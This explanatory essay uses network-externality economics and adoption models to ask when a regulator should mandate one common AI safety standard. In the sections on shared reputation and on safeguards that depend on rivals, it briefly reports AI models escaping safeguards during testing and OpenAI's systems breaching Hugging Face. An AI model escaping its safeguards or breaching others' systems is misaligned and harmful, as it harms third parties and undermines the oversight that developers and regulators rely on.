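# Network externalities in AI safety standards, and when a regulator should mandate a common one

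## Safety standards, network externalities and the regulator's choice

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of requirements or methods meant to keep an AI system's risks within stated limits. It may set out how a developer should test a model before release, how much risk is too much, or what an accident report should contain. Companies, industry groups, governments and international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) all write standards, so a developer often has more than one to choose from. A common standard is one that all developers in a market follow.

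A network externality is the effect that one adopter's choice has on the value of adoption to others, which the adopter does not take into account. The idea comes from the economics of products such as telephones and computers, which gain value as more people use them. Safety standards can work the same way. If most developers test their models by one method, auditors learn that method, insurers learn to set premiums based on its results, and a developer who uses another method has to explain it to both. Without a regulator, the market may converge on one standard, stay divided, or converge on a standard that most of its members would not have chosen. A regulator can mandate a particular standard, making it a legal duty to follow it, but it is difficult to know when to do so.

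### Three kinds of standard

Tassey (1999), in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, defines an industry standard as a set of specifications to which products, processes, formats or procedures must conform. He credits the economist Paul David with dividing standards into compatibility, minimum-quality and reference standards. Tassey himself distinguishes four functions, and Swann (2010), in *The Economics of Standardization*, a report for the British government, lists eight purposes, including health and safety. David's three kinds are enough for the regulator's problem because they differ in how much each adopter depends on other adopters.

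A compatibility standard makes separately produced things work together, as the shape of a plug does. A report format does the same for information. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for interoperability protocols alongside AI laws, proposes a shared machine-readable schema for disclosing AI risks, so that software used by buyers, auditors or foreign authorities could read any developer's disclosure. The only developer using the format would gain almost nothing, since nobody writes software to read one company's files.

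A minimum-quality standard sets a level that a product or practice must reach. In Tassey's example of engine oil, a carmaker specifies the minimum lubrication a new engine needs, and oil companies then compete on price at that level or sell something better. In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget drafted a minimum standard for AI that would require federal agencies to apply specific safeguards wherever their use of AI affected people's rights or safety. A risk threshold above which a developer may not release a model would work the same way. It would protect people from the products of any company that observed it, even if no other company did.

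A measurement standard, which David calls a "reference" standard, defines how to measure something. In AI, a test method for dangerous capabilities specifies which tasks the model attempts, how many tries it gets, which tools it may use and how the tester scores the result. Without an agreed method, two developers can publish the same score and mean different things by it. Tassey describes how buyers and sellers of a complex product dispute performance claims when they have no common test, which raises prices and slows sales. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) treats standards as a basis for insurers and investors to price AI risk, and accordingly includes capability evaluations among the things developers should disclose.

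Actual safety documents combine formats, thresholds and test methods. A threshold means little without a test that shows whether a model has crossed it, and the test result has to reach the regulator in some format. A government that mandates "the standard" may therefore impose all three, although the case for a common format is strong and the case for a common threshold is much weaker.

### Network externalities and compatible products

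*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) starts with the telephone, which is useless to its only owner and becomes more useful with each household that joins the network. Earlier economists had studied communications networks run by a monopolist, while Katz and Shapiro asked what happens when several firms compete. They distinguish direct effects, where more users means more people to connect with, from indirect effects, which run through complementary goods. A personal computer with many owners attracts more software, which benefits a buyer who has no particular wish to connect with other owners. Similarly, foreign carmakers at first sold less partly because buyers knew that few garages could service the cars. For a safety standard, the complementary goods would be audits and testing tools.

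An externality is an effect on others that the adopter ignores. A household buying a telephone weighs the calls it will make and receive, but not the gain to everyone who can now call it, so too few people join when there is a single network. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), adds the qualification that when two networks compete, whoever joins one stays out of the other, and the loss to the second network's users partly offsets or even outweighs the benefit to the first's. Network externalities therefore give a government some reason to want adopters on the same network, but much less reason to favour whichever standard's backers ask for help.

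Katz and Shapiro's central point is that compatible products share one network, whoever makes them. Stereo record players of every brand could play the same records, so the supply of records depended on the total number of players. Quadraphonic players, which used four channels of sound, came in rival technologies that could not play one another's discs, so the supply of records for each technology depended on its own number of users. With some care, the same reasoning can be applied to safety standards. If an auditor or regulator accepts a test report prepared under one standard as evidence under another, the followers of both standards share a network in Katz and Shapiro's sense, even though the texts differ. A mandate is therefore only one way to get the benefits of a common standard.

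Katz and Shapiro model buyers who must guess how large each network will be before they buy, and look for outcomes in which the guesses come true. When products are incompatible, the same costs and tastes can support some outcomes in which a single firm serves everybody and others in which several firms survive. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and so it does dominate. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility even where it would benefit society, while those with small networks tend to favour it even where it costs more than it is worth. Firms as a group gain less from full compatibility than society does, so any industry-wide standard they would find profitable is also socially desirable.

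That last result may not carry over to AI safety, because it depends on compatibility being a one-off expense. When compatibility also raises the cost of each unit sold, Katz and Shapiro show that firms may agree on a common standard too readily, and may even use it to cut output together. Safety testing and auditing are recurring costs, so this could easily be the case that applies to AI. They also find that a standard shared by only some firms can be profitable for its members but harmful overall, because the members ignore what outsiders lose. Katz and Shapiro declined to draw policy conclusions "at such an early stage in the analysis", though they noted that governments influence the outcome through patent law, rules on payments between firms, and antitrust exemptions for industry groups.

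### Installed base, tipping point and lock-in

A standard's installed base is its existing adopters. The tipping point is the share of adopters above which a standard tends to take the whole market, because newcomers gain more by joining it than by joining a rival. Lock-in occurs when later adopters choose the leading standard even if they would prefer another. Farrell and Klemperer describe a typical course in which small events can shift the market early on but hardly anything can later, so the first adopters' preferences count for more than those of everyone who follows. Adopters who fail to coordinate may instead split into incompatible groups. Emmanuelle Auriol and Michel Benaïm have modelled which of these outcomes to expect.

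The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because typewriters had it, and manufacturers kept building it because typists knew it. Economists still disagree about whether it was a mistake. Farrell and Klemperer separate the question of whether QWERTY won a fair contest at the time from whether switching today would be worth the cost. They also caution that lock-in is "seldom absolute". David, whose history of QWERTY made the case famous, argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence, the influence of early events on where a process ends, is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. A safety standard's lead from an early start is therefore not by itself a reason for a regulator to act.

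A standard's installed base can also outweigh official backing for a rival. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, recount how ISO and the international telephone authorities developed a suite of networking standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in competition with TCP/IP, the protocols that now carry the internet. The European Community and large manufacturers, including IBM, supported OSI, while universities backed TCP/IP. By the early 1990s many of the ISO committees working on OSI were corresponding by email that ran over TCP/IP, and government mandates for OSI faded away. OSI also struggled because committee compromises had made it so complex that working versions were hard to build.

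TCP/IP, the winning standard, had a serious fault of its own. It offered no way to verify the source address of a data packet, so an attacker could pose as a trusted computer. Repairs came slowly, partly because a more secure protocol brings little benefit to its first users while everyone else stays on the old one. Bucknall and colleagues fear that the same will happen with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a format for connecting AI systems to outside tools, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. By February 2026, there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to AI systems. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts, while MCP took about 15 months. The number of servers doesn't measure how heavily they are used, but it suggests that an AI standard can become widely installed in less time than most legislatures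 need to draft a bill.

### The regulator's options

The regulator may do nothing, or only monitor. *AI Model Registries* (2024) advised governments against mandatory standards and licences because safety evaluations and incident reporting were still immature. It recommended a form of monitoring instead, a register of AI models from which officials could gather information for later rules. The advice therefore has to be checked again as testing improves.

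A regulator can instead support one standard without compelling anyone to use it, through a subsidy or the state's own purchases, as Cabral and Kretschmer discuss in *Standards battles and public policy*. *Position* predicts that purchases will drive much of the adoption of its disclosure schema, with large public buyers demanding machine-readable disclosures within one to two years and the main cloud providers converging on a single schema within about three. The precedents it cites took longer. The European Union's data protection regulation took six years from proposal to enforcement, and the information security standard ISO 27001 needed about a decade to spread widely among businesses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also proposes an approach between voluntary adoption and a mandate, in its case for norms on how laboratories should support their safety claims.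 It argues that voluntary adoption by individual laboratories is a classic coordination failure and that a government mandate is too slow, and would start with requirements from publication venues and support from research funders.

A minimum duty legally requires developers to reach some level of safety but lets them choose any acceptable standard for doing so. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator who sets a minimum level of safety, with strict penalties, for the companies that create general-purpose AI, for the specialists who adapt it to particular uses, or for both. In this model, weak rules on the specialists alone can reduce safety, while suitable rules on both groups can improve both safety and performance. The model covers how much safety to require and from whom, but not whether the companies should all follow the same standard.

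A mandate for one common standard removes developers' choice among standards. A regulator can impose it early, while few developers have committed to one, or late, once experience has shown how the competing standards perform. European authorities mandated a standard for second-generation mobile telephones very early, while the American regulator left the choice to the market. A law can also combine a mandate with some choice by imposing a minimum duty and naming one standard as sufficient proof of compliance, as the European Union's AI Act does.

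The arguments for a minimum safety duty and for a common standard rest on different externalities. An unsafe AI system can harm people who neither built nor bought it, which is reason enough to require safety from every developer. To justify a common standard, the regulator has to show separately that developers, or the people they affect, gain from every developer following the same one.

### The two errors

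A mandate can lock in a poor standard. Tassey warns that standardization may prolong an old technology by discouraging investment in the next one. This is a concern for AI because, as Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) point out in *Repurposing the Wheel*, a standard tied to one AI system architecture may not stay useful for long. Correction can be slow, too. In their case study of American workplace safety rules, a new rule can take 10 to 12 years to pass through all seven stages. A common standard also spreads its defects. If all companies follow the same standard, a danger its test misses will go undetected at every company, whereas with several standards it would go undetected only at some.

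If a regulator delays, developers can remain divided among standards, which leads to duplicated audits and results that nobody can compare. They can also settle on a poor standard that is by then expensive to replace. *The Economics and Strategy of Standardization* warns that markets in general may choose an inefficient standard and then fail to move on from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar dilemma over compulsory audits of leading AI companies. A mandate protects against the possibility that market forces are too weak to produce safety, but it may burden developers without a matching gain. Whether mandating or waiting is the worse mistake depends largely on how quickly the candidate standards are improving, and on whether the regulator could revise a mandate faster than the market could abandon a bad choice.

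The economic models that help to weigh these errors were written for products such as telephones and keyboards. In Cabral and Kretschmer's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two products based on personal taste and the number of earlier buyers. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they can help write the standards they later adopt. Katz and Shapiro measure welfare as the combined gains of buyers and sellers, which is reasonable for telephones but too narrow for AI safety. A lax safety standard could suit every developer and customer, and so score well on that measure, while harming other people.

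## Finding out what developers gain from one another's adoption

Suppose that a developer has decided to follow a safety standard and must choose between two, A and B. Some of what it gets from either has nothing to do with other companies: the standard helps its engineers catch faults, and following it costs money. The rest depends on what other developers do. A regulator needs to know how it depends on them, because some of these gains draw developers towards the same standard, while others come from a safer market whichever standards its members follow. A simple formula separates the two:

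Payoff from standard i = vᵢ − cᵢ + w·nᵢ + m·M

Here vᵢ is what standard i is worth to the developer regardless of who else adopts it, and cᵢ is the cost of following it. The number of other developers on standard i is nᵢ, and each adds w to the payoff, so w·nᵢ is the peer-adoption benefit. M is the number of developers in the market who follow any safety standard, and each adds m, so m·M is the market-size benefit. The formula is an illustration, not a published result, and it assumes that each additional peer adds the same amount.

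M is the same whether the developer picks A or B, so m·M drops out when it compares them:

Payoff from A − payoff from B = (net own value of A − net own value of B) + w × (peers on A − peers on B)

Net own value is v minus c, so only w gives a developer a reason to choose a standard because others follow it. A developer could gain a great deal from a market in which everyone takes safety seriously and still have no reason to prefer the majority's standard.

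### A worked example

Suppose A has a net own value of 2 and B has a net own value of 3, with five peers on A and one on B. If w is 0.5 and there is no market-size benefit, A is worth 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 to the developer and B is worth 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The developer joins the majority, although it would prefer B if it had no peers. If instead w is 0, m is 0.5 and M is 6, A is worth 2 + 3 = 5 and B is worth 3 + 3 = 6. The developer picks B, and would do so however the other six were divided.

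Since B is worth 1 more on its own and A has four more peers, the developer follows the majority only if w is above 0.25. Its choice also creates an externality, because joining A adds w to the payoff of each of five other companies, while joining B adds w to the payoff of only one. The developer counts neither gain. If it did, it would choose A whenever w was above 0.125. When w is between 0.125 and 0.25, the developer chooses B, but a mandate for A would leave the seven developers better off in total. Even then, A may be the wrong standard to mandate. If the other six also valued B more highly, all seven would do best on B, and a regulator who looked only at the latest adopter's choice would entrench the worse standard.

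The size of w depends partly on how auditors and regulators behave. If they accepted evidence prepared under either standard, the developer would have six peers whichever it chose, and with w at 0.5 the payoffs would be 5 and 6, the same as in the case with no peer-adoption benefit. Mutual acceptance puts both standards on one network, as compatibility does for products, which turns a peer-adoption benefit into a market-size benefit. Someone would have to check that the two kinds of evidence are equivalent, which may be difficult if the standards measure different things.

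### When too few developers adopt any standard

The market-size benefit doesn't affect which standard a developer chooses, but it does affect whether the developer adopts one at all. Suppose a market has six developers and none follows a standard. Adopting any standard costs a developer 1 and adds 0.5 to the payoff of each of the six, including the adopter. Adopting would leave a developer 0.5 worse off, so none does. Yet each adoption would bring the group 3 at a cost of 1, a net gain of 2. If all six adopted, each would be 2 better off.

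A common standard would not fix this, because disagreement over standards is not what stops developers from adopting one. If the regulator only recommends standard A, adopting it still costs a developer 1, and the developer's own gain is still 0.5. A minimum duty or a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 per adopter would fix it, and either can leave developers free to use different standards.

Peer-adoption benefits can also delay adoption. Suppose a standard has a net own value of −1 and a w of 0.5. The first adopter loses 1, while a developer joining five peers gains 1.5. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* attributes slow adoption of research norms to "first-mover disadvantage", which could describe a standard with strong peer-adoption benefits or one with only a market-size benefit. To tell them apart, a regulator can ask what a developer would do once everyone else had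 adopted. With a strong peer-adoption benefit, the developer will stay, since leaving would lose it 1.5. With only a market-size benefit, it will drop the standard, saving 1 and losing 0.5. The regulator then has to enforce the duty indefinitely, whereas a standard with strong peer-adoption benefits may only need help to get started.

### Where the benefits come from in AI

Developers benefit most clearly from one another's adoption through shared auditors and test tools, because auditors and toolmakers can spread their start-up costs over more clients as more developers adopt the standard. Similarly, an insurer that has studied a standard for one client can reuse the work for the next. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers can make cover conditional on adherence to particular safety standards. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks,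 favours a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers for catastrophic losses. That insurer's conditions could become a common standard in practice, even if no law named one.

The benefit may be small at present, because a shared pool of auditors isn't worth much to developers who seldom commission independent checks. *Epistemic Norms* describes a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making capable systems act in line with human values. A single coder looked for any independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of each paper's central claim, and found none. The sample is tiny, though, and it covers research papers rather than company audits.

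Comparable incident data is a mixed case. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standardized disclosure would help investors, insurers and customers price AI risk. They give the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible returns and λ the investor's aversion to risk. Their argument is conceptual, so the following numbers are only an example. With an expected return of 10, a spread of 6 and a λ of 0.5, the investment is worth 7. If better incident data narrowed the spread to 4, it would be worth 8.

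Some of that gain would come from disclosure in any format. The peer-adoption benefit is only the part that requires developers to use the same definitions, for example of what counts as an incident and the amount of model use against which incidents are counted. Where an analyst can convert one company's reports into another's format, the benefit grows with the whole market rather than with the number of companies using the same format. Companies also under-adopt incident reporting, because the one that reports bears the embarrassment while its competitors learn from the mistake.

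The benefit of using one compliance file in several jurisdictions is mostly not a network benefit. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a single document that covers risk assessment, security, model reporting and incident response, and explains how the company's practices align with both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Any saving from combining the two would be the same if no other developer used the format, so it belongs in v − c. It depends on how many governments accept the file, not on how many companies submit one like it. It would become a peer-adoption benefit if governments accepted a standard only because many developers already used it. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its own safety policy, which suggests that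 the saving isn't decisive for every developer.

Public trust usually depends on how careful developers are across the whole market. Trout treats an industry's reputation as a public good because customers can observe it more easily than the quality of a particular product, so a careless developer benefits from the others' precautions. He thinks this problem is smaller for everyday reliability, since consumers can consult public reviews and tests of how often a chatbot makes things up. He thinks it is greater for businesses, which find it hard to foresee the effects of using AI throughout their operations. Both kinds of customer need developers to be careful, but not to follow the same standard. A safety label could be an exception, because more people recognize a label as more products carry it.

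A shared reputation also means that one developer's accident can hurt all the others. Trout draws on nuclear power, where operators found that they shared one another's reputations, but he points out that AI had not yet had an accident on that scale when he wrote. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) has since reported that in August 2026 OpenAI and other frontier developers were under increased scrutiny after their models escaped safeguards during testing. This is weak evidence of a shared reputation, because several companies had incidents of their own and the scrutiny need not have spread from one to another.

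A developer is less exposed to rivals' accidents when those rivals are safer, whichever standard they follow. A common standard could even increase the damage to reputations. If a company that followed standard A had a serious accident, customers might doubt every other company on A, and w would be negative for this channel.

Trout adds that good intentions would not remove the danger. When developers decide independently whether a model is safe to release, the chance that at least one is wrong rises with the number of developers, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of six developers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is about 26 per cent. If all six relied on a single test with the same 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance of a wrong release would be only 5 per cent, but a failure would lead all six to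 release dangerous models. This supports a common test where a single wrong release does most of the harm. The gain goes largely to the public, so a regulator who measured only what developers gain would miss most of it.

Safety research is another source of market-size benefits. Trout describes it as expensive initially and easy for others to use once published, so competing firms will tend to do too little of it. He cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, though the survey does not measure the shortfall. A new way to detect deception in a model would help developers on any standard, so public grants are a more natural remedy here than a common standard.

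### Measuring the benefits

Most of these classifications rest on argument, and a regulator could check them against evidence of the following kinds.

| Source of benefit | Likely kind | Evidence that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared auditors, insurers and test tools | Peer-adoption | The price of auditing or insuring similar models under a widely used standard and a rarely used one |
| Comparable incident data | Part peer-adoption, part market-size | How well analysts forecast accidents from reports in one format, compared with reports converted from several |
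| One compliance file for several jurisdictions | Mostly the standard's own value | Staff time saved per file, and whether governments accept a standard only after many developers use it |
| Public trust | Market-size, except for a recognized label | Surveys of whether buyers can tell developers apart or know which standards they follow |
| Avoiding harm from a rival's accident | Market-size, with a possible negative peer effect | Changes in the contracts and valuations of uninvolved developers after an accident, grouped by standard |
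| Safety research | Market-size | How often developers use methods published by companies on other standards |

To estimate w, a regulator needs a case in which the number of peers using a standard changed for a reason unrelated to the standard's quality. Counting adopters is not enough, since six developers may each have separately judged standard A the best, in which case w could be 0. If a defence ministry required its suppliers to use A, for instance, the regulator could see whether developers with no defence business then moved to A. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so even a good natural experiment would leave a wide margin of error. The price of an audit is probably easier to measure than the effect of peers on adoption.

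Canayaz and Wang (2024) faced a similar difficulty in their working paper *Crafting an AI Compass*, which estimates how AI standards affect companies. Investment and standards might rise together because a country's AI industry is doing well. They therefore looked for changes in the number of standards that were unrelated to the companies' prospects, and found a source of them in the rotation of temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council. When the temporary members change, so does the share of members on international standards committees who are sympathetic to the Council's permanent members. This changes how many AI standards the committees run by permanent members produce.

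The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a quantity usually varies. An increase of one standard deviation in AI standards from American-run committees raised research and development (R&D) spending at the average US company by 0.24 standard deviations, relative to companies from other countries that run committees. The same increase in standards for exchanging data raised R&D by 0.12 standard deviations, while an increase in privacy standards cut it by 0.61. Company values also rose, by up to 0.14 standard deviations in the first year and 0.46 in the third.

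Standards for exchanging data are the closest of these to the compatibility standards that produce network effects, so the pattern is roughly what one would expect if compatibility helped companies and constraints burdened them. It doesn't provide an estimate of w, because Canayaz and Wang count published standards, not the number of companies using each, and a data format might raise R&D by reducing uncertainty for each company separately. They also assume that the Security Council seats affect companies only through standards, yet they note that temporary members receive more aid from permanent ones, and other parts of such bargains could affect companies directly. Lower R&D after a privacy standard also doesn't show that the standard was a mistake, since company accounts leave out the benefit to the people whose privacy it protects.

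The privacy result is the most relevant to safety rules. It suggests that developers may resist standards that constrain them even if they welcome standards that make their systems compatible, so their enthusiasm for "AI standards" in general is weak evidence that they want a common safety threshold.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers have also said what they want from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety policies that make their precautions depend partly on what competitors do.

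Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the February 2026 rewrite as resting mainly on a collective action problem, in which less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. The rewrite separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, says that the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

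An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay its work as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that could be copied at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay anything.

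The two commitments to delay apply only to models above a high threshold. A model meets it, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research is doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also reserves the right to pause in other circumstances and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

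OpenAI's clause works in the other direction. In the second version of its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

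These clauses are good evidence that each company cares how much its rivals spend on safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. This overhead is a serious handicap against a competitor that spends nothing on safety, but much less of one against a competitor that spends a similar amount on an entirely different safeguard.

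Suppose that strong safeguards are worth 1 to a developer and cost it 3 if it adopts them alone, mostly in lost ground to rivals. Each rival that carries a comparable burden reduces that cost by 0.5. The developer would lose 2 by adopting alone but gain 0.5 by adopting alongside five such rivals. Unlike the free-riding developer in the earlier example, it would keep its safeguards once the others had theirs. The result is the same if the six companies follow six different standards, because the developer only needs its rivals to carry a comparable burden, which a minimum duty can impose.

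The clauses may also overstate how much rivals matter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the new urgency in the company's safeguards work: OpenAI's own systems had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Neither reason is a rival's policy.

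The clauses do point towards a common standard in one respect. Anthropic cannot match its competitors' level of risk reduction unless it can assess that level, and OpenAI cannot confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards unless it can compare them. Common testing methods and a common reporting format would make both tasks easier. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It proposes that third parties decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate, and that countries harmonize their rules, "including standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom.

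The same policy gives a reason not to adopt a common list of safeguards. Earlier versions listed the controls Anthropic would need at each future level of capability, and the company now considers such lists "overly rigid". It prefers to specify what a developer must show and leave the method open. Even its commitment to learn from a competitor's better safeguard requires only an equally good result, not the same technique. So the benefit from peer adoption that developers' own policies support comes from common tests and reports, and a regulator could pursue it without requiring every developer to use the same safeguards.

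## Predicting where adoption ends without a mandate

The payoff formula that separated peer-adoption benefits from market-size benefits assumed that each additional peer adds the same benefit. If the fifth developer to join a standard instead adds more than the second did, a standard that falls behind soon loses its appeal, and the market ends up with only one. If the fifth adds less than the second, a minority standard can keep its followers indefinitely. In *Standardization in Decentralized Economies*, Auriol and Benaïm (2000) work out where adoption ends under each pattern and use the results to advise governments on when to intervene.

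### How the model works

The model has two incompatible standards, A and B, and a long line of adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Each adopter chooses once and never switches. Adopters differ in taste, which the model represents as a position δ between 0 and 1, with A at 0 and B at 1. For an AI developer, δ could stand for how well each standard fits the way its engineers already work. An adopter at position δ gets:

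(1 − δ) × u_A(x) from standard A
δ × u_B(1 − x) from standard B

Here x is A's current share of all adopters, and u_A and u_B give the benefit of each standard at a given share. Both benefits are zero when the share is zero and rise with it. Adopters are short-sighted, meaning they consider the shares on the day they arrive but not where those shares are heading.

An adopter is indifferent when the two payoffs are equal, which happens at δ = u_A / (u_A + u_B). Everyone below that point picks A. If tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same number is the chance that the next adopter picks A:

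P(x) = u_A(x) / (u_A(x) + u_B(1 − x))

Suppose that 40 of 100 adopters use A, and that at these shares u_A is 0.192 and u_B is 0.36. An adopter at δ = 0.3 gets 0.7 × 0.192 = 0.134 from A and 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108 from B, so it picks A. An adopter is indifferent at δ = 0.192 / 0.552 = 0.348, so the next adopter picks A with a chance of 34.8 per cent. This is below A's current share of 40 per cent, so A's expected share falls to about 39.95 per cent. In general, if P(x) is the chance that the next adopter picks A when A's share is x, that share tends to grow when P(x) is above x and to shrink when it is below.

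Chance matters most at the start, because each adoption changes the shares less as the number of adopters grows. Auriol and Benaïm show that the shares eventually settle at a stable point where P(x) equals x. A point is stable if the market returns to it after a small disturbance. If there is only one such point, the market reaches it from any start. If there are two, chance early on can determine which one it reaches, as in W. Brian Arthur's earlier model of competing technologies.

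These results hold for two standards. A sequel, *Convergence and oscillation in standardization games* (Auriol and Benaïm, 2001), found that with three or more standards, the shares may cycle and never settle.

### Aversion, neutrality and tolerance

Auriol and Benaïm define attitudes to incompatibility through a choice between two cities. Someone who owns a right-hand-drive car can go to a city where a coin toss decides which side everybody drives on, or to one where half the drivers keep left and half keep right. Everyone would prefer the coin toss, so drivers are averse to incompatibility. If the choice concerns two incompatible kinds of personal computer instead, Auriol and Benaïm expect most people to prefer the mixed city, which makes computer users tolerant of incompatibility. A person who is indifferent between the two cities is neutral.

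The coin toss gives an adopter the full benefit half the time, so it is worth u(1)/2 on average, while the mixed city is worth u(½). If u(x) = x², which is convex, each extra point of share adds more than the last, and the coin toss is worth 0.5 while the mixed city is worth 0.25. If u(x) = x(2 − x), which is concave, each extra point adds less than the last, and the mixed city is worth 0.75 while the coin toss is still worth 0.5. If u(x) = x, which is linear, each extra point adds the same amount, and both are worth 0.5.

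Rearranging the condition P(x) > x shows why these shapes lead to different endings. A's share grows when:

u_A(x) / x > u_B(1 − x) / (1 − x)

Standard A gains share when it offers more benefit per unit of share than standard B. Under aversion, the benefit per unit of share rises as a standard grows, so a leader tends to pull further ahead. Under tolerance, it falls, so a leader's advantage shrinks as it grows. Under neutrality, it stays constant, so the better standard gains share regardless of its current size.

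The table below shows the chance that the next adopter picks A when A is 20 per cent better than B. The benefits of A and B are 1.2x² and y² under aversion, 1.2x and y under neutrality, and 1.2x(2 − x) and y(2 − y) under tolerance, where x is A's share and y is B's.

| A's present share | Aversion | Neutrality | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 18.7% |
| 30% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 40.2% |
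| 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 70% | 86.7% | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 91.5% | 86.2% |

When A has 30 per cent of the market, it gains share under neutrality and tolerance but declines towards zero under aversion. When it has 70 per cent, it gains share under aversion and neutrality but loses share under tolerance.

### A better standard under aversion

Under aversion, A and B offer the same benefit when 1.2x = 1 − x, which gives a tipping point of x = 1/2.2, or 45.5 per cent. A tends to take the whole market if its share is above that point, and B tends to if A's share is below it, even though B is worse.

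The better standard, A, can fall behind even from an equal start. If each standard has one adopter, the next adopter has a 45.5 per cent chance of picking B. If it does, A's share falls to a third, and the chance that the following adopter picks B rises to 77 per cent. There is about a 35 per cent chance that the first two newcomers both pick B, which would leave A with a quarter of the market and only a 12 per cent chance of attracting the next adopter.

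A larger advantage lowers the tipping point, to 33 per cent if A is twice as good as B and to 9 per cent if it is ten times as good. Auriol and Benaïm show that a standard wins from any starting share only if it has a "pronounced advantage". Its benefit per unit of share when it has almost no adopters must exceed its rival's when everyone uses the rival. No standard can meet this condition with the squared benefits used here, because the benefit per unit of share is close to zero for the first adopters.

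Auriol and Benaïm measure welfare as the average benefit per adopter, taking everyone's taste into account:

W = (u_A + u_B)/2 − u_A × u_B / (2(u_A + u_B))

If everyone uses A, u_A is 1.2, u_B is 0 and W is 0.60. If everyone uses B, W is 0.50. At the tipping point, u_A is 0.248 and u_B is 0.298, so W is 0.273 − 0.068, or about 0.21. Compared with everyone using A, choosing the wrong standard lowers W by 0.10, but staying split near the tipping point lowers it by nearly 0.40. A regulator who is sure that aversion is strong should worry more about getting everyone onto a common standard than about finding the best one.

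That calculation also limits the case for a mandate. A regulator that doesn't know which standard is better would get 0.55 on average by choosing at random. Without a mandate, the market would eventually reach either 0.50 or 0.60, so such a regulator can be confident only of saving the time the market would have spent divided between the standards.

### A better standard under tolerance or neutrality

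Under tolerance, the two standards offer the same benefit per unit of share when 1.2(2 − x) = 1 + x, which gives x = 1.4/2.2. A settles at about 64 per cent of the market and B at about 36 per cent, whatever the initial shares. At that point u_A is 1.041 and u_B is 0.595, so W is 0.818 − 0.189, or about 0.63.

A mandate for A would reduce this to 0.60. A's existing users would gain little from the newcomers, and users better served by B would have to give it up. Without a mandate, A would drive B out only if it were at least twice as good.

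Under neutrality, A wins from any starting share and W ends at 0.60, so a mandate wouldn't improve the final result, but it could bring it about much sooner. In the model, nobody can leave B, so A can gain share only by attracting a proportion of newcomers larger than its current share. Under the model's rule for how shares move, if A is 20 per cent better and starts with 10 per cent of the market, the total number of adopters has to multiply by roughly 100,000 before A reaches 50 per cent. An industry with a handful of frontier developers could not grow that much.

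A regulator cannot tell which case applies by watching how fast a standard spreads. Auriol and Benaïm find that a successful new standard follows an S-shaped curve in all three cases, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This shape matches the historical record for new technologies. To distinguish aversion from tolerance, the regulator needs evidence of what adopters gain, which is harder to collect than a count of adopters.

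### The policy conclusion

Auriol and Benaïm conclude that governments should intervene under aversion, to speed up agreement and to steer adopters away from the worse standard. Under neutrality or tolerance, they recommend letting adopters experiment, at least in the early stages.

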